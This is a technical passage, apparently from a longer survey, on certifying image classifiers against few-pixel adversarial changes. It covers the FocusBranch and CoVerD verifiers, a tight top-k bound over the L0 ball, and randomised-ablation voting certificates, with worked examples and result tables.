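CoVerD requires all k changed pixels to lie in the same block. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues published in November 2026, can instead fix the positions of only some of the changed pixels. At k = 5, for example, it can try to prove that no change to one particular pixel and any four others alters the label. One such proof covers all of the roughly 15.6 billion sets of five that contain that pixel.

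If a proof fails, FocusBranch fixes a second pixel, then a third, and so on. It needs to check a pair only if both of its pixels failed individually, and a triple only if all three of its pairs failed. For example, if 40 of the 784 pixels fail, only 780 of the image's 306,936 pairs remain to be checked. FocusBranch passes any set that still fails with all k pixels fixed to the exact solver.

FocusBranch can also use coverings, either for all k pixels, as CoVerD does, or for fewer pixels while the others remain free. It samples each option on the image and starts with the one it estimates will be fastest. On one 1,000-neuron network at k = 5, FocusBranch certified 61 of 70 images using both ways of splitting, 56 when it could only split coverings, and 49 when it could only fix pixels one by one.

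The main comparison covers 13 networks, with up to 100 images each. Deng and colleagues first ran attacks and removed every image with a known successful attack within the budget. Each remaining image had a time limit of 30 minutes, or an hour for the largest network, on a server with four graphics processors. The table gives the number of images certified. In it, "CoVerD" means the version with the tighter bound.

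| k | Images with no known attack | FocusBranch | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD certified only 100 of the 740 images at k = 5, but its time limit was 30 minutes, a tenth of the one its developers had used.

Some of FocusBranch's lead comes from checking many blocks in one batch, which CoVerD can't do. To remove this advantage, Deng and colleagues repeated the hardest tests on one processor with no parallel work. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still certified more images (292 against 197) and was 5.5 times as fast on those that both tools certified. On convolutional networks, it certified slightly fewer (140 against 155) at about the same speed. Fixing only some of the pixels rarely helps on these networks because their bounds depend heavily on a few pixels, and if even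 one position is left free, the bound has to account for the worst of them. FocusBranch then almost always falls back on covering all k pixels, as CoVerD does.

### Network sizes and running times

The next table shows FocusBranch's results on six of the 13 networks. Each entry gives the number of images certified out of those with no known attack, followed by the mean time for the certified ones. The mean excludes images that reached the time limit, so difficult images typically take longer.

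| Network | Neurons | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained for few-pixel changes | 384 | 89 of 89, under 0.1 s | 70 of 73, 5 s | 49 of 61, 54 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 91 of 91, 5 s | 47 of 68, 192 s | 13 of 59, 401 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 84 of 84, 9 s | 67 of 67, 49 s | 55 of 62, 131 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 68 of 68, 17 s | 32 of 54, 305 s | 4 of 47, 602 s |
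| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 4 of 5, 302 s | – | – |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 8 of 9, 793 s | – | – |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of neurons. The convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 neurons was easier to verify at k = 5 and k = 6 than the fully connected one with 1,000. Colour images are harder because three pixels of a CIFAR-10 image contain nine colour values, which makes the bounds looser. When Deng and colleagues retrained the 1,000-neuron network to resist few-pixel changes, the number of images certified at k = 6 rose from 13 to 29. Five of the 13 networks had such training, so the totals are more favourable than they would be for ordinary networks.

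Results close to the time limit can also change from run to run, because the planner relies on measured times. When Deng and colleagues repeated one of the single-processor tests with the same settings, FocusBranch certified 18 images instead of 15, and CoVerD certified 12 instead of 18. They have since made FocusBranch's planning less sensitive to small differences in timing.

It is practical to run attacks first, then use an exact verifier on the images they fail to break. FocusBranch checks whole levels of pixel sets together before it calls the solver, so it can be slow to find an attack that a dedicated search would find quickly. If the verifier runs out of time, it may still be able to certify robustness for a smaller k, as the table shows.

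None of these experiments used a network with more than 34,688 neurons or images with more than 1,024 pixels. A 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST image. With blocks of the same size, a covering for k = 4 would need about 64⁴ (17 million) times as many blocks, and each check would involve a much larger network.

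## Bounding the network's output over all few-pixel changes at once

CoVerD's original bound is computed as if all the pixels in a block could change together, although the attacker can change only k of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added a tighter bound that allows for at most k changes. For any linear function of the pixels, it adds up the k most damaging single-pixel changes, which gives the exact minimum over the L0 ball.

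### Enclosing each neuron between two linear functions

The fast verifier uses linear bound propagation. For each neuron, it finds two linear functions of the pixels that bound the neuron's value from below and above on all allowed images. The minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper one over those images give a range for the neuron's value.

Before its ReLU, a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, so it can serve as both of its own bounding functions. The ReLU itself is not linear. If its input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, two straight lines enclose it:

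$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a common choice of α, which is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. If zero is not strictly inside the range of z, the ReLU is linear over that range and the enclosure is exact.

To bound the output from below, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs, then replaces each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive or its upper line if its weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until the bound depends only on the pixels.

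Interval bound propagation is a simpler and faster method that passes on only a range for each neuron. These ranges don't show which neurons depend on the same pixels, so the bounds on the output can be looser. In a small example by Xu and colleagues, intervals put the output between −56 and 32, while linear bounds put it between −42 and about 24.

### The smallest convex region around the ball

Linear bound propagation uses the attacker's budget only to compute the minimum or maximum of a linear function. These extremes are the same on the L0 ball as on its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the ball.

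Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the hull with a scaled distance. Suppose that pixel i has the value $x_i$ in the original image and can take any value from $a_i$ to $b_i$. Its scaled distance is the distance it has moved, as a fraction of the distance available in that direction:

$$\delta_i(x') = \begin{cases} (x'_i - x_i)/(b_i - x_i) & \text{if } x'_i > x_i, \\ (x_i - x'_i)/(x_i - a_i) & \text{if } x'_i < x_i, \\ 0 & \text{if } x'_i = x_i. \end{cases}$$

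For example, if a pixel can range from −1 to 1 and moves from 0.7 to 0.3, it covers 0.4 of the 1.7 between 0.7 and −1, so its scaled distance is 0.235.

Their theorem is that the hull consists of all images in the input box, where every pixel is within its limits, that satisfy

$$\delta_1(x') + \delta_2(x') + \dots + \delta_n(x') \le k,$$

where n is the number of pixels. Without the limits of the box, this inequality describes a polytope, a region with flat sides. It resembles an L1 ball, but stretched by different amounts in different directions.

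In the earlier example of a uniform grey image with three pixels and k = 2, the image (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) is outside the L0 ball because all three pixels have changed. Each pixel has a scaled distance of 0.5, and the total of 1.5 is less than k, so the image is inside the hull. The white image (1, 1, 1) has a total of 3 and is outside. The hull is the cube with its eight corners cut off.

One half of the proof shows that the region in the theorem contains the hull. An image in the L0 ball has at most k changed pixels, each with a scaled distance of at most 1, so these distances sum to at most k. The ball therefore lies in the region, and so does its hull, because the region is convex.

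The other half shows that the region is no larger than the hull. Every point of a closed, bounded convex region is a weighted average of its corners, so it is enough to show that each corner is in the L0 ball. Suppose some pixel of a corner is only part of the way to its limit.

- If the total is below k, we can move this pixel slightly in either direction without leaving the region. The supposed corner is then the midpoint of two other points in the region, which is impossible for a corner.
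- If the total is exactly k, a second pixel must also be part of the way, because k is a whole number. We can move one pixel slightly towards its limit and the other slightly back, or the reverse, and keep the total at k. The point is again a midpoint.

Every pixel of a corner is therefore either unchanged or at a limit. Each pixel at a limit adds 1 to the total, so a corner has at most k of them.

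### Adding up the k worst changes

A verifier can compute bounds over the hull without constructing it. Take a linear function with weights $w_i$. Changing pixel i alone can lower the function by at most the size of

$$c_i = \min\bigl(w_i(a_i - x_i),\; w_i(b_i - x_i)\bigr),$$

which is zero or negative. The effects of different pixels simply add up, and the attacker can change at most k pixels, so

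$$\min_{x' \in B_k(x)} \sum_i w_i x'_i \;=\; \sum_i w_i x_i \;+\; \text{the sum of the } k \text{ most negative } c_i.$$

The attacker can reach this minimum by moving those k pixels to the limits that lower the function most. To find the maximum, the verifier adds the k largest possible increases.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the rule with the neuron $2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$. The original image is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), which gives the neuron a value of 3.95. All pixels range from −1 to 1, and k = 2.

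| Pixel | Most damaging move | Effect on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | −0.3 to −1 | −1.4 |
| $y_2$ | 0 to 1 | −3 |
| $y_3$ | 0.65 to −1 | −11.55 |

Adding only the two most negative effects gives a lower bound of 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 = −10.6. The box allows all three changes, so its bound is −12. The polytope without the box gives 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, because the third pixel can then use the whole budget and change by twice its limit.

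These differences can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the full example, a second neuron computes $-4y_1 + 2y_2 + 3y_3$, and the output is 8 plus twice the first neuron's ReLU minus the second neuron's ReLU. The goal is to prove that the output is never negative.

| Region | First neuron | Second neuron | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −12 to 12 | −9 to 9 | −1 |
| Polytope alone | −19.15 to 9.95 | −7.25 to 8.75 | −0.75 |
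| L0 ball (top-k rule) | −10.6 to 9.55 | −7 to 7.95 | 0.05 |

With the top-k rule, the first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 7.95, so the output is at least 8 − 7.95 = 0.05. This bound is exact, because changing the first two pixels gives the image (−1, 1, 0.65), whose output is 0.05. No verifier could prove the property for the whole box, because the box contains the image (−1, 1, 0.7), whose output is −0.1. But that image differs from the original in all three pixels.

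### Nearly equal volumes, very different bounds

The polytope's poor result is surprising because its volume is almost the same as the hull's. If V is the volume of the box, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that

$$\text{vol(polytope)} = V\,\frac{k^n}{n!}, \qquad \text{vol(hull)} = V\,\frac{k^n}{n!}\sum_{r=0}^{k-1} (-1)^r \binom{n}{r}\Bigl(1 - \frac{r}{k}\Bigr)^{n}.$$

For 20 pixels and k = 2, the polytope's volume is only 0.002% larger than the hull's, and both are less than a trillionth of the box's. The relative difference between the polytope and the hull shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows.

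The polytope's extra volume is in thin spikes, where one pixel goes beyond its limit. The spikes for any one pixel make up ((k − 1)/k)ⁿ of the polytope's volume. With n = 20 pixels and k = 2, that is about one millionth, yet the spikes extend to twice the permitted distance. A linear function takes its minimum over a polytope at a corner, so the tip of a spike can determine the bound however small the spike's volume.

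The polytope's bound uses k times the worst single change, while the box's bound uses the sum of all of them. Which is tighter depends on how unequal the changes are. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the methods on random blocks of up to 200 pixels for three MNIST networks, the box certified more blocks than the polytope at k = 5 and k = 6. On a fully connected network, CoVerD was slower with the polytope's bound than with its original one. At k = 1, the polytope and the hull are the same, so the polytope's bound is as good as the top-k rule.

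### Colour images

An attacker who changes a colour pixel can set its three colour values independently. The pixel's worst effect is therefore the sum of the worst effects of its values:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \min\bigl(w_{ij}(a_{ij} - x_{ij}),\; w_{ij}(b_{ij} - x_{ij})\bigr).$$

The verifier then adds the k most negative of these sums. Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), each value can range from 0 to 1, and the weights are 2, −1 and 3. The worst effects are −1, −0.8 and −2.7, so this pixel's sum is −4.5.

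Applying the greyscale rule to the k worst colour values would be unsound for an attacker who can change k pixels, since at k = 1 it would count only the −2.7. Using the 3k worst colour values would be sound but looser, because they could come from up to 3k different pixels.

The hull theorem also holds for colour images. A colour pixel's scaled distance is the largest of the scaled distances of its three values, and the total over all pixels must again be at most k.

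### Earlier versions of the rule

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version of the rule. For each first-layer neuron, it adds or subtracts the k largest absolute weights, then uses ordinary intervals for the rest of the network. This assumes every pixel can move by the full range from 0 to 1 in either direction. But most pixels in an MNIST image are black and can only become brighter, so a black pixel with a positive weight cannot lower the neuron. In the example above, where the range has length 2, assuming full moves would give a lower bound of 3.95 − 14 − 6 = −16.05, which is worse than the box's −12.

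A loose bound can still be useful if the network is trained to satisfy it. Chiang and colleagues trained networks to increase the lower bounds on their margins. Fully connected MNIST networks trained for k = 4 and k = 10 had certified accuracies of 90.8% and 86.8%. On CIFAR-10, the network trained for k = 10 had a certified accuracy of 25.6% and classified only 37.0% of unaltered images correctly. The formula as written counts colour values, three per pixel, so if it was applied that way, the CIFAR-10 certificates for k = 10 cover only three whole pixels.

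Convolutional networks did worse, with certified accuracies of 75.9% on MNIST at k = 4 and 13.8% on CIFAR-10 at k = 10. One reason is that interval bounds allow a different worst-case set of k pixels for each first-layer neuron at the same time. If a neuron takes input from only a 3 × 3 area of a greyscale image, ten changes can cover all nine pixels, and the bound is no better than one that lets every pixel in the image change. Chiang and colleagues enlarged these areas to 11 × 11, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

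Xu and colleagues solved the corresponding problem for text, where an attacker may replace a limited number of words with synonyms. Their algorithm goes through the sentence word by word and keeps the lowest value a linear function can reach with each number of replacements. Each word contributes separately to the function, so the result is the same as adding up the most damaging replacements.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen credit both papers with the idea, but say the earlier bounds cover only greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1. They extend the rule to colour images and to any range of pixel values. Their hull theorem also gives the exact region over which the rule computes its bounds.

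### Faster exact verification

The top-k rule usually fails to certify even one-pixel changes when it is applied to a whole image. The rule is exact for linear functions, so the error comes from the linear bounds on the ReLUs. Restricting the changes to a block of pixels narrows the neurons' ranges, which tightens these bounds.

CoVerD can therefore use the rule on each block to check whether any change to at most k of its pixels could alter the label. In the tests on random blocks, the rule never certified fewer blocks than the box and often certified more, especially for large blocks or small k, so CoVerD can start with larger blocks.

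Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured the effect on CoVerD's hardest tests, running each three times with different random choices. The table gives the speed-up on robust images. "PGD" in a network's name means the network was trained against attacks.

| Network | k | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 4 | 4.68 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5 | 7.07 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 6 | 5.89 |
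| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 5 | 3.00 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 3 | 1.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 5 | 3.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 4 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmallPGD | 3 | 1.45 |

The geometric mean is 3.16. These figures leave out images on which the original CoVerD reached the five-hour limit in all three runs, so they understate the improvement on the hardest cases. ConvSmall had three such images, and the new version proved each robust in 72 to 148 minutes.

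For images that are not robust, the new version ran at 0.85 to 4.99 times the speed of the old one. A tighter bound helps less here, because no valid bound can certify a block that contains a successful attack. The new version was slower only where both versions finished within minutes.

Each call to the fast verifier takes about as long as before. The graphics processor divides the pixels among many parallel threads. Each thread keeps the k most negative effects it finds, and the processor then merges these lists. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen store the effects in single rather than double precision to save memory.

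Serre, Müller and colleagues explain in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that the fast verifier, GPUPoly, uses custom arithmetic to keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen do not describe how they round the stored effects, which could matter for soundness. Rounding to the nearest value could make a lower bound slightly too high, but this would affect a certificate only if the bound were extremely close to zero.

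## Certifying by voting over randomly chosen pixels

The verifiers described so far follow a change through every neuron, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2019, works with networks of any size because its proof uses only the network's outputs. It certifies a classifier built around the network, not the network itself.

1. Train the network on images in which all but s randomly chosen pixels are hidden.
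2. To classify an image, make many copies of it, each showing a fresh random choice of s pixels.
3. Run the network on every copy and return the label with the most votes.

With s = 45, each copy of an MNIST image hides 94% of the pixels. An attacker who changes a few pixels therefore leaves most copies unchanged.

The network must distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi give each greyscale pixel two input values, its brightness v and 1 − v, and set both to zero when the pixel is hidden, a combination no visible pixel can have. Filling hidden pixels with the average grey instead works almost as well. It reduced the median certificate on MNIST from 8 pixels to 7 and did not change the median on CIFAR-10.

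### How many votes a change can affect

An image with d pixels has $\binom{d}{s}$ possible copies. Let p be the share of them that the network labels A, and suppose an attacker changes k pixels. A copy that shows none of these pixels is the same before and after the attack, so its vote is the same too. There are $\binom{d-k}{s}$ such copies, so the share that shows at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{d}{s}.$$

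At worst, all of these copies had voted for A and now vote for something else. The share for A is then still at least p − Δ, so A keeps its majority whenever

$$p > \tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta.$$

For an MNIST image with s = 45 and k = 8, the ratio of the two binomials is a product of eight fractions:

$$\frac{739}{784}\times\frac{738}{783}\times\dots\times\frac{732}{777} \approx 0.622.$$

The first fraction is the probability that a copy hides the first changed pixel, the next is the probability that it also hides the second, and so on. Δ is therefore about 0.378, and the image is safe against every eight-pixel change if more than 87.8% of copies vote for its label.

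This argument holds for any network and any attacker, including one who knows all the weights. Poor training can't make the certificate wrong, but the winning class will get fewer votes, so the certificates will be smaller.

### The ceiling on the certificate

A vote share cannot exceed 1, so no image can receive a certificate once Δ reaches ½. With s = 45, Δ is 0.480 for 11 changed pixels and 0.511 for 12. Even a unanimous vote therefore certifies robustness to at most 11 changed pixels.

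Solving the condition above for k gives a useful approximation, which is slightly too high:

$$k \approx \frac{d}{s}\,\ln\frac{1}{1.5 - p}.$$

For a given vote share, showing half as many pixels doubles the certificate. But the network classifies sparser copies less accurately, so the vote share falls. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST. The last column of the table follows from the formula for Δ.

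| Pixels shown, s | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

The median counts misclassified images as failures, so a median of 8 means certified accuracy at k = 8 is at least 50%. With 20 pixels shown, the certificates are small because the votes are divided, while with 60 or more, the votes are nearly unanimous and the ceiling limits the certificates.

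The ceiling matters even more on ImageNet. Among the images the classifier certified for the correct class, the median certificate was 63 pixels with s = 500, 33 with s = 1,000 and 16 with s = 2,000, close to the ceilings of 69, 34 and 17. A better network could classify more images correctly, but it could hardly increase the certificates of images already classified correctly unless it also worked with fewer visible pixels.

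### Estimating the vote from a sample

An MNIST image has about 4 × 10⁷³ copies with 45 visible pixels, so the full vote has to be estimated. Levine and Feizi classify 1,000 copies to find the leading label, then 10,000 new ones to estimate its share of the vote. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate upwards, because the label was chosen for doing well in that batch. The procedure comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which describes Gaussian smoothing, a related method for the L2 distance.

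The certificate uses a lower confidence bound on the share instead of the observed share. If $n_A$ of n copies vote for A, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value $\underline{p}$ at which a count this high would have only probability α:

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(n, \underline{p}) \ge n_A] = \alpha.$$

Suppose 8,800 of 10,000 copies vote for A and α is 5%. The observed share of 0.88 would be enough for eight pixels, but the lower bound is about 0.875, so the certificate covers only seven. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is $0.05^{1/10000}$, or 0.9997, and sampling does not reduce the number of pixels certified.

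The 5% is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound too high for a given image, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the bound is correct, the certificate covers every change within the budget. Levine and Feizi also repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with 100,000 copies and lowered α to 0.1%, and the median certificates did not change.

A deployed classifier also has to sample. It abstains if the top two labels have similar counts, and otherwise returns the top one. With probability at least 1 − α, it either abstains or returns the label that the full vote would give. With s = 45, it abstained on 0.45% of clean MNIST images.

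An attack within the certified budget can still make the classifier abstain, because the certificate guarantees only that the true share stays above one half. With a sample of 10,000, the classifier would usually abstain at a share of 0.501 but would answer about 98% of the time at 0.52. A tester who needs the classifier to answer, and not just to avoid a wrong answer, can therefore require a lower bound of ½ + Δ + 0.02. With s = 45, this reduces the certified budget by at most one pixel, because each additional pixel adds at least 0.03 to Δ.

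### Counting the runner-up's votes

The rule p > ½ + Δ treats all votes against A as if they went to a single rival. If the runner-up B has share q, the attacker can lower A's share to p − Δ and raise B's to q + Δ, so A stays ahead whenever

$$p - q > 2\Delta.$$

With two classes, this rule is the same as the first. With more classes, it can certify more pixels. For example, if A has 75% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the first rule certifies four pixels at s = 45 and the second certifies six. The largest number of pixels that can be certified is the same for both rules.

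Levine and Feizi gave both rules but used the first. The second needs simultaneous bounds on every class, and they warned that this could increase the estimation error when there are many classes. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the second rule in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. They allow each of the c bounds a failure probability of α/c, so all of them hold with probability at least 1 − α. With 100,000 copies, this adds little estimation error even for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where the second rule raised certified accuracy at k = 1 from 60.2% to 63.4%.

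The benefit is largest when copies show few pixels and the wrong votes are spread over many classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, used the second rule on MNIST with 25 visible pixels and found a median certificate of 10 pixels, compared with Levine and Feizi's 5. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the second rule cannot be improved without further information about the network, because for any larger change, some network with the same vote bounds would change its label or produce a tie. In the worst case, every copy that shows a changed pixel switches from A to B. Their radius is slightly larger in theory because they round the bounds to whole-number multiples of $1/\binom{d}{s}$, the only values a vote share can take. With so many possible copies, the rounding has almost no effect,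 and they report negligible differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The improvement over Levine and Feizi's results comes from the runner-up bounds.

### Keeping a label among the top few

Some systems return several labels, and it may be enough that the correct one is among them. Jia and colleagues extend the certificate to the t labels with the most votes. To push a label with share p out of this group, an attacker has to lift t rivals above it, and the votes that change have to be divided among them. If $P_u$ is the combined share of the u weakest of the t strongest rivals, the label stays in the group whenever

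$$p - \Delta > \min_{1 \le u \le t} \frac{P_u + \Delta}{u}.$$

Suppose the correct label has 30% of the votes, its three strongest rivals have 35%, 15% and 10%, and t = 3. The weakest of these rivals alone (u = 1) gives the condition Δ < 0.10. The two weakest together give Δ < 0.117, because the attacker has to raise the votes of both. On CIFAR-10 with s = 50, Δ is 0.095 for two pixels, so the correct label would remain in the top three after any two-pixel change, although it does not win on the clean image. Jia and colleagues prove that the certified radius is at most one pixel below the best possible.

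### Replacing pixels instead of hiding them

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) developed a rival method at about the same time in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. It keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a different one chosen at random, rather than hiding it. The network's input therefore doesn't mark which values are original.

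Their certificate comes from asking which noisy copies are more likely to arise from the original image than from the altered one. In the worst case, the network votes for A on exactly the copies that most favour the original. Take black-and-white pixels that keep their value with probability 0.8, and an attacker who changes one of them. That pixel shows its original value in 80% of copies before the attack and in 20% after it. The worst-case network spends its first 0.8 of vote share on these copies, which leaves only 0.2 after the attack. The remaining copies are four times as common after the attack, so A keeps its majority if

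$$0.2 + 4\,(p - 0.8) > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, if } p > 0.875.$$

For the same amount of information per pixel, ablation requires a lower vote share than random flipping to certify robustness to a one-pixel change. A binary pixel that flips 20% of the time conveys 0.278 bits on average. Showing each pixel with probability 0.278 conveys the same amount, and the required vote share is then only 0.778.

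Levine and Feizi make a similar comparison for ImageNet, counting single colour values and assuming for simplicity that all values are equally likely. They set both methods so that certifying robustness to one changed value requires a vote share of 0.596. Each ablated copy then contains 116,168 bits of information about the original, and each noisy copy contains about 50,590.

Computing Lee and colleagues' certificate was also slow. For ImageNet it took about four days for each noise level and radius, but the result could be reused for any image. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) reduced this to 2.5 milliseconds, not including the time to run the network on the noisy copies. The noise acts on each value independently, so only the positions where the two images differ affect the comparison. For r changed values, the number of cases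 falls from as many as (d + 1)² to 2r + 1. The certified accuracies remain 54%, 34%, 24% and 18% for one, three, five and seven changed colour values.

Bojchevski and colleagues also use different noise rates for zeros and non-zeros. Most of an MNIST digit is black, so flipping 20% of all pixels covers the background in white specks. On black-and-white MNIST, they lowered the rate for black pixels to 10% and kept 20% for white ones. By the calculation above, this raises the required vote share for one changed pixel from 0.875 to 0.889 for a white pixel and 0.938 for a black one. But the noisy copies are clearer, so the winning class gets enough extra votes to make up for this. The method certified more images against erased white pixels and about as many against added ones.

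The advantage is much greater on sparse data such as graphs. In a citation network, where the attacker changes the words recorded for each article, the average certificate covered 10 deletions or 3.4 additions, compared with about 2 of either for ablation and for Lee and colleagues' noise. Ablation needed to show the classifier a fifth of all entries to remain accurate, which alone limits the certificate to three changes. Ablation therefore does better than random replacement on photographs, but not on every kind of input.

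### Certified results on images

The table gives the best median certificates, in whole pixels, for ablation on three datasets. The "leader only" rows are Levine and Feizi's results from 2019. The "runner-up" rows are Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2023 measurements of Jia and colleagues' version.

| Dataset | Rule | Pixels shown | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | leader only | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 |
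| MNIST | runner-up | 25 of 784 | 93.1% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | leader only | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | runner-up | 15 of 1,024 | 64.7% | 10 |
| ImageNet | leader only | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 |

On Fashion-MNIST, Pal and colleagues list a median of 16 pixels for Levine and Feizi's version. Without ablation, comparable networks correctly classify about 99% of MNIST images, 93% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of ImageNet images. Ablation therefore lowers accuracy slightly on MNIST and by about 15 points or more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

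Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. With 75 visible pixels, Levine and Feizi's network correctly classified 99.3% of ablated training images but only 74.1% of ablated test images, even though training almost never repeated the same ablated copy of an image. Better training could narrow this gap and improve the certificates without any change to the theory.

Jia and colleagues compared several randomised methods on 500 test images per dataset, using 100,000 randomised copies of each image and α = 0.1%. The ablation method left 50 pixels visible in each copy on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The figures are certified accuracies in per cent.

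| Method | CIFAR-10, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | ImageNet, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, converted from L2 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Random replacement | 18.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| Ablation, leader only | 70.4 | 67.0 | 61.0 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 58.6 |
| Ablation, runner-up | 74.6 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| Ablation, correct label in top three | 88.6 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 74.0 | 71.2 | 69.2 |

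On ImageNet, ablation's certified accuracy falls very little between one changed pixel and five, since fewer than 10% of the ablated copies include any of the five. With 500 images, Hoeffding's inequality requires subtracting 5.5 points, so the 60.8% supports a claim of about 55% for the distribution the images were drawn from.

Certificates also exist for much larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 at k = 24, Hammoudeh and Lowd report a certified accuracy of 37.3% for the runner-up rule and 29.0% for the leader-only rule. Their own deterministic voting method has higher medians than either rule, at 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10.

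### What the vote share leaves out

A proof based only on vote shares has to allow for a network that changes its answer whenever a copy shows a single altered pixel, but real networks are less sensitive than that. Lee and colleagues tested every possible one-pixel and two-pixel change to black-and-white MNIST images, where each pixel has only one other possible value. Their voting classifier withstood all one-pixel changes on 95.4% of images, and the certificate proved this for 92.1%. For two-pixel changes, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The certificate therefore missed about 3 percentage points of true robustness for one pixel and about 15 for two.

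This experiment used random replacement, so it does not measure how loose the ablation certificates are. But both methods are loose for the same reason, and more copies would not fix it. Lee and colleagues show that a certificate can be tighter if it uses the classifier's structure. For a decision tree that uses each input at most once, they compute the exact worst case under random replacement.

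### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied random hiding and replacement to text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words and certifies a text against insertions, deletions and substitutions. The deletion rate depends on the text's length, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be classifiable. An attacker who adds words therefore also changes the rate, and the proof must account for this change. Huang and colleagues note that adapting the rate matters less for images, which usually have a fixed size.

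Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify a safety filter that reads a text and an image together. The attacker may append words to the text and alter the image within an L2 distance. Separate certificates for the text and the image can't simply be combined, because the attacker can change both at once. Delattre and colleagues derive a single bound that covers both, using random replacement for the text and Gaussian noise for the image.

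They avoid hiding words because that works badly against appended text. If an attacker appends three words and each is hidden with probability 0.25, a copy hides all three only 1.6% of the time, so Δ is 98.4%. Random replacement does better because the noisy versions of the clean and attacked texts overlap more.

Their filter also requires far less than a majority vote. It flags an input if more than 0.0046% of noisy copies look unsafe, which makes a warning very hard to suppress. A lower threshold would also allow certificates against more pixel changes for ablated images. If a detector gave a warning whenever more than 10% of copies voted for one, a unanimous warning on an MNIST-sized image with s = 45 would survive changes to about 37 pixels instead of 11. However, there would be more false alarms, and the certificate would cover only warnings, so an attacker could still cause one on a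 harmless image.

On the 100 text–image pairs in the main comparison, the average certified image radius was 3.76 with one appended word. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing four pixels moves an image by at most √12 (about 3.46), so this radius covers any such change. Certification took about 500 seconds per input for 10,000 copies on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

Other researchers are trying to reduce this computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by Gaussian smoothing takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or almost two minutes per image with 100,000 copies of each. The RRISE method trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates the predictions so that the resulting radii hold with high probability.

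*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification almost ten times as fast. It reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that radius covers any change to one whole pixel, for which ablation certifies 74.6% (k = 1). Earlier smoothing with the same type of noise reached 29.2% at this radius. A gain this large should be checked independently by ordinary sampling, because an error in the linear approximation could inflate the vote shares.

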